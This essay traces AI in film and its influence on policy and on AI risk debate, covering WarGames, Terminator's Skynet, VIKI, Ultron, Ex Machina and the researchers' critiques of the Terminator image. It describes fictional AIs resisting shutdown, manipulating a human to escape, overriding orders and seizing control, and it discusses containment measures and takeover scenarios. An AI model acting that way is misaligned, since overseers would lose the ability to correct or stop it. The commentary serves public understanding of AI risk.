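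New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) describes a second way the film influenced policy. Members of Congress watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking. Here too, lawmakers were interested in the film's young hacker rather than its computer. Congress passed the first federal provisions in 1984 as part of a crime bill, and these grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law against hacking.

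### The fight over the NSA

NSDD-145 made the director of the NSA the "National Manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with power to review and approve all standards, techniques and equipment. A steering group of cabinet secretaries and a committee chaired by Latham ranked above him. The NSA supplied the committee's permanent staff.

Other agencies had objected to this while the directive was still in draft. The CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, which sets the draft beside the 1977 policy, questioned whether a military agency could lawfully take on the protection of private information, and suggested asking the Attorney General. It warned that the plan would severely curtail the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that set technical standards for government. It also warned that, because offices were rapidly buying word processors,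 the Secretary of Defense would become responsible for practically all the government's information processing, and departments might lose the right to buy their own machines. A later CIA comparison (1984) objected that the NSA, until then one of ten equal members of the committee for communications security, would get a "predominant role".

Some of these objections were about bureaucratic power, since the CIA stood to lose offices and budget authority. The legal worry was more serious, because the NSA's job was to spy on foreigners and its charter barred it from spying on Americans. The directive's text is narrower than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of every computer server and network in the United States. Under the text, private companies were to receive encouragement, advice and, where appropriate, assistance, and the NSA couldn't monitor an agency's systems without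 telling that agency's head. Within the government, though, the NSA's reach went beyond military secrets. The steering group later approved a policy on "Sensitive, but Unclassified" information in federal systems, a category with no obvious limits.

At first, not everyone outside the intelligence agencies opposed the directive. The GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony by Congress's auditors, called it a positive step and found it broadly in line with a House subcommittee's recommendations. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, became the directive's best-known opponent. According to Kaplan, he wrote the bill that took away the new powers.

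That bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for setting security standards for the government's unclassified computers, with technical advice from the NSA. It did not cover military or classified systems. Reagan signed it in January 1988, although it undid a large part of the directive he had approved.

The directive's committee, the NTISSC, was issuing rules during the dispute, although MEL Magazine's history claims that privacy concerns kept it from ever forming. The committee's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection*, dated July 15, 1987, set a minimum level of protection for federal computers. A revised version of NSDD-145 followed in July 1990. *WarGames* had helped start an argument about which agency should guard computers, and Congress settled it on civil liberties grounds that do not come up in the film.

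### Skynet

*The Terminator* opened in October 1984, less than six weeks after Reagan signed the directive, and dealt with the danger that the directive had left out. In the film, the fictional company Cyberdyne Systems builds a computer called Skynet to run America's defenses. Almost everything viewers learn about Skynet in this first film comes from Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029. He says that people trusted it to run everything, and then it "got smart". It saw all humans as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided on extermination "in a microsecond". After a nuclear war, it hunts the survivors with machines. When the human resistance under John Connor defeats it, Skynet sends a robot in human skin back to 1984 to kill Connor's mother, Sarah, before he is born. Reese follows to protect her, and she crushes the robot in a hydraulic press.

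*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives Skynet a fuller history and a different motive. Cyberdyne's computers fly uncrewed stealth bombers perfectly, so Congress funds Skynet and the military removes human decisions from strategic defense. The system goes online on August 4, 1997, learns rapidly, and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet responds by launching missiles at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

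In this version Skynet, like HAL, kills after people decide to disconnect it. It understands deterrence well enough to get one half of humanity to destroy the other, whereas WOPR doesn't know that its missiles would kill anyone. The two films also give different causes for the danger. WOPR never becomes conscious, and it comes within seconds of starting a war because it is still working on its original task. *Terminator 2* explains the danger entirely by Skynet becoming conscious, and says very little about what it was trying to do before. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a military computer is safe until it becomes conscious, but the researchers' scenario doesn't depend on self-awareness.

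*Terminator 2* also moves the decisive struggle from the future war to a company's laboratory. Skynet's inventor, Miles Dyson, is working from a chip left over from the first robot. Sarah sets out to murder him, can't do it, and instead tells him what his work will lead to. He helps her destroy it and dies doing so. In this film, stopping the research before anyone finishes the machine works. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), however, the US military's in-house software developer has obtained Cyberdyne's patents and is building Skynet itself. A virus is crippling the country's networks, and a general reluctantly gives Skynet control so that it can remove the virus, which turns out to be Skynet itself. John Connor goes looking for Skynet's central computer and learns that there isn't one, only software running on machines all over the world, so he can't disable it by hand as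 Bowman did HAL.

Later sequels kept adapting the machine to newer technology, but the robots changed much less. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet hides inside an operating system that links everyone's devices. In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Legion, an AI for cyberwarfare, takes its place. The series made familiar the Terminator image, which presents AI danger as armed, hostile robots under a self-aware computer.

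### The Matrix and VIKI

*The Matrix* (1999) is set after a war between humans and machines. The rebels don't know which side struck first, but they know that humans darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines responded by growing people in pods as a source of energy, and they keep them quiet with a simulation of life in 1999. This wouldn't work in practice, because a human body consumes more energy in food than anyone could get back out of it. The film's lasting idea is that a machine could control people through what they see and believe, without using armed robots. The trilogy ends in 2003 with a truce, which is rare in films of this kind.

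In *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI reasons from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires robots to obey people unless an order conflicts with the first, and the third requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the others. The first law is manageable when one robot is dealing with one person, such as a child it can pull out of a river. But VIKI applies it to humanity as a whole, so every war counts as harm that robots allow by doing nothing, and taking control seems to be what the law requires.

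The second law can't stop VIKI, because it makes an exception for orders that would lead to harm. The designers wrote the exception so that nobody could use a robot as a murder weapon, but once VIKI believes that leaving people in charge is harmful, the exception also requires it to refuse an order to stand down. Asimov had explored a gentler version in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which computers that run the world economy quietly sideline their opponents for the good of humanity, whereas VIKI takes over openly.

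Sonny, the dissenting robot, agrees that VIKI's reasoning is logical but finds it "heartless". His maker made him able to disobey the laws, and he uses that ability to help destroy VIKI. The film therefore resolves the problem of a badly generalized rule with a machine that has fewer rules and good judgment, but it doesn't explain how anyone could check that judgment beforehand.

### How "Skynet" became a common word

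VIKI's reasoning is much easier to connect with the researchers' scenario, yet hardly anyone uses "VIKI" as a word for dangerous AI. Skynet had the advantage of exposure, since *Terminator 2* was the highest-grossing film of 1991, and sequels and a television series repeated the name for decades. Skynet also had no face on screen until *Terminator Salvation* (2009), so for twenty-five years audiences could picture a frightening robot but knew the computer behind it only by name. This made the name easy to apply to nearly anything, including a drone program, a network of cameras or a chatbot.

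Some real systems share the name of Skynet, the self-aware computer in *The Terminator* (1984). Britain has used it for its military communications satellites since 1969, and the NSA later gave it to a program that searched Pakistani phone records for suspected terrorist couriers. Neither system was self-aware, but the name made both easy to write headlines about.

By 2013 Gizmodo's British site could run the headline "How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics" and expect readers to understand it. The two uses that Goode found among journalists, as a warning and as mockery, were both still current in politics in 2026. The word "Skynet" combines the ideas of a computer controlling weapons, becoming conscious, and deciding to kill everyone, so somebody who thinks the last two are absurd may dismiss the first as well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues described this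 happening in 2018, when they were campaigning against autonomous weapons. Senior defense officials had dismissed the risk on the grounds that their experts didn't expect "the Skynet thing", but the campaigners were worried about people using such weapons for mass killing, which could happen without a computer rebelling.

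## Avengers: Age of Ultron and the Sokovia Accords, 2014–2016

*Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) repeats much of Skynet's story inside a superhero series. Tony Stark, a former arms manufacturer who fights in powered armor as Iron Man, builds a computer system to defend the Earth, and it decides to exterminate humanity. In a work of the same title, Ventura remarks that seeing *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* might have warned Stark. The film spends more time than most of its predecessors on how such a project goes wrong, because its heroes are the builders and their colleagues.

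### A secret project

Those colleagues are the Avengers, a team that beat back an alien invasion of New York in an earlier film. They raid a laboratory in Sokovia, an invented country in Eastern Europe, to recover a scepter left over from the invasion. Wanda Maximoff, a young Sokovian who can enter people's minds, gives Stark a vision of his friends lying dead while a larger alien force attacks. One of his company's bombs killed her parents. She lets him leave with the scepter, hoping, according to the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, that fear will drive him to build something that destroys him.

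Stark's fear has some basis, since the aliens did come once, and in *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018) the Avengers lose to a bigger attack. *Age of Ultron* presents his response, a defense that nobody has to operate, as the mistake. His AI assistant JARVIS already directs a squad of robots called the Iron Legion, and a more advanced AI called Ultron would let them guard the planet on their own. Steve Rogers, the soldier known as Captain America, later tells him that innocent people die every time somebody tries to win a war before it starts.

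Stark finds something like a network of neurons in the scepter's gem and thinks he can turn it into the AI he needs. He has three days before his teammate Thor, a god from another world, takes the scepter away. He tells only Bruce Banner, the physicist who turns into the Hulk, because he doesn't want a debate. Shmoop's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* quotes him refusing to hear that "man was not meant to meddle" and saying he sees "a suit of armor around the world". Banner thinks it sounds like a cold world but helps anyway. The film blames both Stark and the lack of oversight. When the others find out, they are almost as angry about the secrecy as about the machine. Thor, who knew more about the scepter than Stark, never had a chance to object.

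After three days of work without success, the Avengers hold a party while JARVIS keeps trying combinations until one works. When Ultron wakes, it has access to the internet, Stark's files, robots and a workshop. No human is in the room, and JARVIS tries to stop it but fails.

An engineer might well call leaving the test running on a connected network the worst mistake in the project, yet the characters hardly discuss it. They ask instead why Stark built Ultron and why he didn't tell them. In *Building Ultron*, the neuroscientist Dwayne Godwin (2015) lists some precautions that would have applied: isolated computers, restricted power and connectivity, no access to manufacturing, and a slower processor. Godwin doubts that any of these would hold a superintelligence permanently. But Ultron is a confused voice without a body in its first minutes, and unplugging a cable might have been enough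 to contain it then.

### From peace to extinction

Ultron reads about the Avengers and humanity and almost immediately decides that the way to achieve peace is the Avengers' extinction. It walks into their party in a body made of damaged robot parts, plays back Stark's wish for peace, and announces its conclusion. Wanda joins Ultron to take revenge on Stark, but later reads its mind and discovers that it plans to kill everyone.

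Part of Ultron's motive is crude logic. The Conversation's *Mini-megalomaniac AI is already all around us* compares it to the idea that a computer would choose a stopped clock over one running two seconds slow, because the stopped clock is exactly right twice a day. By the same logic, a planet without people is perfectly peaceful because it has no wars. Colossus and VIKI also took a protective task too far, but both still wanted humanity to survive, whereas Ultron seeks peace through human extinction.

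The other part is closer to contempt. The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Avengers: Age of Ultron'* describes a trailer in which Ultron tells the heroes, "You want to protect the world but you don't want it to change," and asks how anyone can save humanity without letting it evolve. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* quotes a speech in which Ultron mentions Noah and the dinosaurs and says that God throws a stone at the Earth whenever it starts to settle. These speeches improve Ultron as a villain but make it a less useful example of a misspecified goal.

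The film is vague about how much of this is Stark's doing. According to the Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki, Ultron wakes up self-aware although Stark's work had not got that far, so much of its mind presumably came with the alien gem. On that reading, Stark's error was to switch on something he had found and didn't understand. In the studio's synopsis, on Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers: Age of Ultron*, he creates Ultron "unwittingly". Wanda is harsher on Stark, telling Rogers that Ultron can't tell saving the world from destroying it and asking him where he thinks it got that from. In the comics, as Godwin notes, Ultron began as an AI experiment that rapidly improved itself and escaped human control. Godwin finds this version more prescient and more frightening, and it is closer to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion.

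### Escape, missiles and a falling city

The Avengers smash the robots at the party, but one flies off with the scepter, and Ultron escapes through the internet. After that, destroying one of its bodies achieves little, as John Connor learned about Skynet in *Terminator 3*. Both films attribute this to a network connection, which they present as bad luck.

The team next fears that Ultron will get nuclear launch codes. Ultron tries, but an unknown hacker keeps shutting it out. According to Marvel Heroes Library's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Stark visits internet servers in Oslo and discovers that the hacker is JARVIS, which survived Ultron's attack by hiding in the network. The safeguard against nuclear war is therefore a program that everyone believed was gone, acting without orders. Governments in the film have no working defense of their own, and no character remarks on this. *WarGames*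 built its climax around a computer guessing launch codes, but *Age of Ultron* deals with the problem in a few lines.

Ultron meanwhile keeps rebuilding itself. In Sokovia it makes a stronger metal body and an army of drones. It then uses the scepter to control Helen Cho, a geneticist, and has her grow a body from synthetic tissue and vibranium, a rare metal, with the gem in its forehead. Ultron's self-improvement is almost entirely physical, and its plans get no cleverer as its bodies get tougher. While Ultron is transferring its mind into the new body, Wanda reads its thoughts and changes sides, and the Avengers steal the body before the transfer is complete.

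Without missiles, Ultron lifts a large part of Sokovia's capital into the sky, intending to drop it like a meteor and cause a mass extinction. The Avengers evacuate the people and shatter the city before it lands. Godwin calls this a brute-force scheme that people can easily understand and defeat. He thinks a patient AI would do better by watching, waiting and nudging events for decades, because humans notice sudden changes but respond badly to slow threats. By this stage all the blame falls on the machine, and the questions about Stark's judgment and secrecy do not return until the sequel.

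### Vision

Before that battle, Stark and Banner decide to install JARVIS in the stolen body. They again use the gem without the team's consent, only days after their first attempt went wrong. Given the evidence he has, Rogers is right to try to stop them by force. Thor arrives and brings the body to life with lightning, because he has learned that the gem is powerful enough to help against Ultron.

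The new being, Vision, says that it is neither Ultron nor JARVIS and that it is on the side of life. It also admits that it might be a monster without knowing it, and so may have no way to make the Avengers trust it. This is the film's best line about AI safety, since a dangerous system and a safe one could both claim to mean well. The film gets around the problem with a magical test that no real laboratory has. Vision picks up Thor's hammer, which an earlier scene established only the worthy can lift, and the argument ends.

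In the final battle, Vision enters Ultron's program and disconnects it from the network. Ultron then exists only in its robots, so the heroes can finish it off by destroying all of them. Godwin writes that Ultron could be defeated once it had "placed himself in a bottle". This is the second time in the film that a friendly AI saves humanity from an unfriendly one, after JARVIS protected the launch codes from Ultron.

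Godwin finds hope in JARVIS, which learned its ethics over many years with Stark, more as a human brain learns, and suggests that part of the answer may be to "raise your children well" instead of relying on Asimov's laws or another failsafe. The film gives reasons to doubt this. JARVIS had behaved well as an assistant with limited power, which is little evidence of how it would behave in a nearly indestructible body. JARVIS also completed Ultron while nobody was watching. And Stark's second secret project succeeds under much the same conditions as the first, so a viewer could conclude that his method was sound and the first project failed through bad luck.

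*‘Avengers: Age of Ultron’ and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Zehr, 2015) draws a more cautious remedy from the computer scientist Susan Epstein's idea of "collaborative intelligence". Engineers would deliberately build less capable machines and leave people the work they do better, such as problem solving. The machines would need more supervision, which would help keep them in check. Stark, by contrast, wanted a system that would let the Avengers stop working.

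### What the Sokovia Accords require

*Captain America: Civil War* (2016) begins about a year later. Wanda, now an Avenger, diverts a bomb in Lagos, but it destroys part of a building and kills aid workers from Wakanda, a fictional African kingdom. Thaddeus Ross, the US Secretary of State, then presents the team with the Sokovia Accords, an agreement among 117 countries. The Accords require the Avengers to stop operating as a private organization and to act only when a United Nations panel judges it necessary. Members who refuse to sign must retire, or become criminals if they carry on.

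Stark signs the Accords because he feels responsible for Ultron and for the deaths in Sokovia. Air Force officer James Rhodes, former spy Natasha Romanoff, and Vision, the team's only AI, also sign. Vision makes the calmest case for oversight. He observes that catastrophes have multiplied along with superheroes, and argues that "conflict breeds catastrophe", a line quoted by the anthropology writer Emma Louise Backe (2016).

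Rogers refuses. He has recently discovered that the fascist organization Hydra had infiltrated the security agency he worked for, and he trusts his own judgment more than that of officials whose agendas may change. Sam Wilson, a former pararescueman, supports him. Wanda is still undecided when Stark has Vision confine her to the team's headquarters, and she then joins Rogers. Clint Barton, an archer who had retired from the team, and Scott Lang, a newcomer, also join him.

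Helmut Zemo, who lost his family in Sokovia, wants the Avengers to destroy each other. He bombs the ceremony in Vienna where governments are due to ratify the Accords and frames Rogers's oldest friend. Rogers pursues Zemo without permission, and the two factions fight at a German airport. During the fight, Vision, the AI that favored restraint, accidentally shoots down Rhodes and leaves him partly paralyzed. The authorities lock up most of Rogers's group in a high-security prison, and he later breaks them out.

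The film gives few of the Accords' terms. The lawyer Prachi Tadsare (2021), in *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium*, collects more from later films and series. The UN panel can register heroes' DNA and biometric data, and can have people detained indefinitely without trial for breaking the law with their powers, threatening public safety or obstructing enforcement. Tadsare traces these terms to an American federal law in the comic on which the film draws. The screenwriters turned that law into an international agreement with few changes, which makes it a very odd treaty.

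The parts of the Accords shown in *Civil War* do not restrict building an AI. The panel approves missions, but Stark built Ultron at home between missions with his own equipment, so he could have done the same under the Accords without anyone's approval. Vision signs as a superhero, and nobody proposes to inspect how it works. Stark's armor also uses F.R.I.D.A.Y., the AI that replaced JARVIS, which can analyze Rogers's movements during a fight and work out how to counter them. The governments responded to the city's destruction without addressing the AI that caused it, whereas the international coalition in *Atlas* (2024) exists specifically to fight AI.

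### How lawyers and political scientists read the Accords

People who wrote about the Accords mostly treated them as a way of controlling weapons or soldiers. *Power, Security, and Superheroes as WMDs*, a chapter from Hillsborough Community College, uses the Accords to teach students how states deal with weapons of mass destruction. The film supports this reading, since Ross compares the absence of Thor and the Hulk to losing track of a pair of nuclear bombs.

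Ashley Miller and Rachel Slattery, in Salon's *The Sokovia Accords wouldn't work* (2016), also describe the Avengers as a weapon based in a single country with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. They doubt that a dominant power would willingly submit such a weapon to international regulation. They list drones, cyberwarfare tools and semi-autonomous robots among the real cases that raise the same questions. Their doubt about regulation would apply equally to a country with a commanding lead in AI.

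Miller and Slattery add that an accord, unlike a treaty, has no legal means of enforcement. Tadsare thinks the Accords probably do count as a treaty. This is the better view, because under international law a document's status depends on what states have agreed to do, not on what they call it. But the detention terms may break a peremptory norm (a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside), which would make the Accords void.

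The political scientist Steve Saideman accepts that somebody should oversee the Avengers. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blogging* (2016), he rejects the UN, recalling that a UN official refused air support when safe havens in Bosnia came under attack, and that genocide followed. He also finds the film's choice "artificially stark", because the team would need permission for every operation and face jail for any disobedience. Saideman suggests a committee that reviews operations afterward and has a range of penalties. It would rely on "Fire alarms, not police patrols", reacting to signs of trouble instead of watching everything. This could work for a team whose mistakes destroy a building, but it would be useless against another Ultron, because the first mistake could leave nobody alive to report it.

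Backe was disappointed that a film about international policy barely discusses how the Accords would work, and that its characters settle every disagreement by fighting. Reviewers disagreed about the film's politics. The Daily Beast's *The Politics of Captain America* (2016) called it a conservative manifesto, and Paste's *The Curious, Might-Makes-Right Politics of Captain America* (2016) said it retreated into "facile us-versus-them thinking" after the more intricate *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Captain America: Civil War*, *The Economist* sided with Stark and recommended UN supervision.

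Tadsare also asks whether such stories affect what people believe, using the legal scholar Michael Asimow's image of popular culture as both a mirror that reflects beliefs and a lamp that shapes them. The film reflects a common picture of the UN as a world government and of treaties as laws that bind individuals. Tadsare is less sure that it teaches viewers that international law is impressive but unenforceable. The essay includes no evidence from audiences, so Tadsare's answer is an informed guess.

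### Transcendence and Ex Machina

The superintelligence in *Transcendence* (2014) is a computer copy of the mind of Will Caster, an AI researcher. His wife Evelyn and a friend make the copy as he is dying, after anti-technology activists poison him. Evelyn connects it to the internet. It makes a fortune, builds a laboratory in a desert town, and develops microscopic machines that heal sick people but also let it control them. The government and the activists join forces against it, and Evelyn, who has come to fear it, agrees to carry in a virus. The copy lets the virus spread, which destroys it and shuts down the world's networks and electricity. The ending suggests that it had always meant well. The Avengers know that Ultron is hostile, but Caster's opponents may have destroyed a benevolent machine, and wrecked modern life to do it, because they had no way of checking its intentions.

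*Ex Machina*, which premiered in December 2014, takes place almost entirely in one isolated house. Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to judge whether the robot Ava can really think. According to GeekWire, Ava's mind comes from data that Nathan gathered by turning on microphones and cameras all over the world. Nathan eventually reveals that he is really testing whether Ava can manipulate Caleb into helping it escape. Ava succeeds. Caleb reprograms the locks, Ava and another robot kill Nathan, and Ava walks out, leaving Caleb trapped. Nathan took precautions that Stark neglected by keeping Ava in a locked room at a remote site, but he let it talk to someone who could open the door. Ava also has a simpler motive than Ultron, since Nathan intends to replace it with a newer model.

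### What audiences, critics and scientists made of Ultron

*Age of Ultron* earned $1.405 billion worldwide, making it the fifth-highest-grossing film at the time. Apple TV's *Avengers: Age of Ultron* lists 281 favorable reviews out of 375 on Rotten Tomatoes. TheWrap's trade report *‘Avengers: Age of Ultron,’ ‘Ex Machina’ Reflect Hollywood’s Growing Obsession With Artificial Intelligence* warned against crediting superheroes for all of the film's success, because stories of AI going wrong were tapping into a wider anxiety. The earnings of other films don't support this. *Transcendence* took in $103 million, about as much as it cost to make, and *Ex Machina* made $38.3 million on a budget of $15 million. The previous Avengers film had earned about $1.5 billion with an alien invasion and no rogue AI.

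TheWrap has better evidence on why filmmakers liked the subject. Mark Digby, the production designer of *Ex Machina*, told the site that voice-activated phones and laptops had made intelligent machines easier to believe in and had "allowed us to dream a bit further".

Many articles about *Age of Ultron* mentioned famous people's warnings about AI. Zehr cites Elon Musk's statement in late 2014 that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, Bill Gates's agreement in January 2015, and an article co-written by Stephen Hawking. GeekWire claimed that *Age of Ultron* and *Ex Machina* "reflect the current fear mongering" from these men. This is unlikely for *Age of Ultron*, because its writer and director, Joss Whedon, had an outline by December 2012 and the main filming ended in August 2014, before Musk or Gates made those remarks. Still, the coincidence gave journalists a ready-made subject,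 and readers encountered the film and the warnings in the same articles.

In the Motion Picture Association's *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?*, James Barrat, who had written a book about the dangers of AI, worried that so many films about evil AI may have desensitized people to a real problem, because the humans always win in Hollywood films. He had not yet seen *Age of Ultron*. He expected a real superintelligence to resist being unplugged, and thought it would probably exist in the cloud, where there is no plug.

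Two AI researchers at the University of Washington disagreed with Barrat. Daniel Weld thought it far-fetched that an AI would "come up with free will, motivation and try to hurt us", and was more worried about cybercrime and privacy. His objection applies to Ultron, but not to Barrat's argument, which needs only a machine that pursues its goals, without free will or malice. Hannaneh Hajishirzi predicted that AI would not be able to act against its designers for at least 25 years. The Singapore Consensus reported limited cases of this in 2026, earlier than she had predicted.

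The Conversation was skeptical for a more technical reason. It argued that to take over the world, AI would have to join up the many programs that already make loans, trade stocks and pick out suspects. Separate companies had written those programs in different languages, with different data and rules, so they would not cooperate unless somebody designed them to. This is a fair objection to the idea that ordinary software might spontaneously unite, but it has less force against a single system that, like Ultron, can write software and take over other machines.

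Several critics noticed how human Ultron is but drew opposite conclusions. GeekWire called the wish to destroy mankind or dominate the planet "human ambitions and foibles projected upon imagined inventions", and saw little reason for alarm. Godwin agreed about the anthropomorphism but thought it made the film too comforting, because a real superintelligence might have motives nobody could understand, so people should be "doubly wary" of it. AI risk researchers have made much the same objection to such plots.

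The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry calls *Age of Ultron* "perhaps the smartest superhero film yet made", mainly for how skillfully Whedon gives a crowd of heroes their own powers and jokes. It also criticizes the film as disconnected from the real world, with an apocalypse that works only as a plot device and causes no real fear. Its complaint that none of Marvel's villains "are us" doesn't quite fit Ultron, which one of the heroes built in his laboratory because he was afraid.

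## Researchers on AI risk argue with the Terminator image, 2007–2026

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. In his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argued that people reasoned from the films as though the events had happened somewhere, a subtler mistake than believing the films.

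Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing storytelling from forecasting. A forecaster has to spread belief over many outcomes and often has to admit ignorance, while an author has to pick one outcome and fill it with detail. Readers would not enjoy a novel that listed probabilities much as an honest forecast has to, and Yudkowsky shows this with a parody in which the hero who boards an alien spacecraft is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%.

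People then refer to the chosen details by a short name. "The Matrix" stands for a series of claims: machines defeat humanity, keep people alive, store them in pods and feed them a simulation. Each extra claim makes the combination less likely, but the name makes it feel like a single idea to accept or reject.

Yudkowsky measures the evidence needed to identify the right future in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one future from 2^100 (about a million trillion trillion) takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four candidates remain, and two more bits identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to find a possibility worth discussing, and someone who starts by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that step.

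Films also influence what people argue about. *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long war, so they ask who will win, rather than how many different kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on how its builders set it up. Yudkowsky noted that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of Skynet's attack in *Terminator 2*. But when he said "Suppose we build a very smart AI", people replied that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if citing a historical case. He once did the same thing, indignantly defending a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the man was fictional.

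The essay's logic is more convincing than its psychology. Yudkowsky suggested that a two-hour film might seriously damage a viewer's judgment, relying on experiments in which a glimpse of a single word changed people's estimates. Many well-known results of that kind have since failed to replicate, and he had no measurements of film audiences.

*From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on a blog about technology and democracy, quoted a reader who objected to dismissing fiction altogether. The reader called this "the latest gambit" of hard-core futurists, a group in which the blogger included Yudkowsky. The objection has some merit, because risk researchers also reason from invented scenarios. A fair test for any scenario, filmed or not, is whether its argument still holds when the details change, and Skynet's reason for launching its missiles still holds without the time travel.

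### Good-story bias

Yudkowsky took part of his argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's survey *Existential Risks* (2002), which called the problem "good-story bias".

1. Much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels.
2. Suppose this shapes their sense of which futures are realistic.
3. Writers choose futures that make good stories. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor, "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so hardly anyone makes one.
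4. Dramatic futures will therefore feel more familiar, and more likely, than they should. Dull ones will seem far-fetched.
5. Somebody who suspects this bias should move some belief from the dramatic futures to the dull ones.

The second step is a supposition. Bostrom offered no data for it and described the research on how people misjudge risks as ambiguous. He also thought the correction might raise the total probability of an existential disaster. A filmgoer who followed his advice would worry less about a war against robots and more about the kind of quick end that studios would not finance as a film.

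Bostrom's own AI scenario is of this kind. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process. He placed such a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough ranking of possible causes of sudden extinction, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in.

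### Six complaints about the films

News coverage kept using the Terminator image, which Yudkowsky disliked. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers. She recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". This is her recollection rather than a count of articles, but others remembered the same pattern. In a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists for doing this.

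Researchers most often complain that the films show AI as hating people rather than being indifferent to them. Harris called spontaneously malicious AI "a cartoon fear". The journalist Kelsey Piper, who covers AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged the field with its robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) quotes both and replies that they have misremembered the film. Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat, and in *Terminator 2* because they are trying to switch it off. Hatred does appear in *The Matrix*, where a program compares humanity to a plague, and Ultron's speeches come close to it.

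skluug is right about Skynet on this point but goes a little too far in calling its behavior "instrumental convergence", the researchers' term for the way almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. The term applies only if the machine has some further goal, and neither of the first two films reveals what Skynet wants to survive for. HAL is a better example, because it tells Bowman that it is protecting the mission.

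Another complaint concerns consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that the main worry was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. *Terminator 2* seems to treat consciousness as the danger, but its story would work just as well if Skynet never became self-aware. Skynet learns at great speed and controls the missiles, which would be enough to make its operators panic and to let it retaliate.

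Robot bodies matter even less to the danger. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in Slow Boring in 2022, the journalist Matthew Yglesias responded to a BBC article that reassured readers AI was a long way from being able to control a body. He called this a red herring, since Skynet kills most of its victims with nuclear missiles before any android appears. But androids fill most of the films' running time, and Yglesias admits that somebody who saw the films once, twenty years ago, will probably think of Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun.

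Researchers disagree about whether Skynet's sudden awakening is realistic. Skynet attacks within a month of going online, which skluug considers fairly faithful to the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, in which a single system rapidly becomes able to endanger humanity. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has described slower routes, in which people come to depend on systems that gather influence until some breakdown leaves the machines in charge. The news site Vox took "influence" to mean persuasion and used his work to argue that an AI disaster "won't look like the Terminator". Christiano replied that this was a mistake and that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant, so even the slow version may end with armed machines. The film is less realistic about the period before the crisis, when Skynet's bombers have a perfect record,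 whereas real AI systems have already misbehaved in tests while far too weak to threaten anyone.

A lone inventor is convenient for screenwriters. To stop Skynet in *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor needs to persuade only Miles Dyson, and his laboratory is then burned. Yglesias thinks she is naive, because armed forces that fear their rivals will keep paying for the same research, and he credits *Terminator 3* with showing this when the military builds Skynet anyway. *Colossus* showed the same problem in 1970, with two superpowers building the same machine in secret. Tony Stark and Nathan in *Ex Machina* are closer to the stereotype, although Nathan owns a large company.

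The films are hardest to defend against the remaining criticism, that their machines can be beaten. Yudkowsky contrasted their long wars with "a superintelligence snapping nanotechnological fingers". Skynet can invent a time machine, but its robot is destroyed in a hydraulic press, and skluug concedes that the machines never do anything particularly clever. For skluug, it would therefore be more honest to call real AI risk "worse than Terminator" than to say it is unlike the films. Colossus does win, but only because its builders gave it every advantage before the story began.

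### The case that the films are right

The complaint about the beatable enemy is the strongest of the six against treating the films as forecasts, but none of the six undermines the two premises that skluug considers sufficient: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Those premises make both the films and the danger plausible because a capable machine would resist being switched off, and in most of these films somebody tries to switch it off. Skluug therefore thinks that anyone asked "Is this like *The Terminator*?" should answer yes, except for the time travel.

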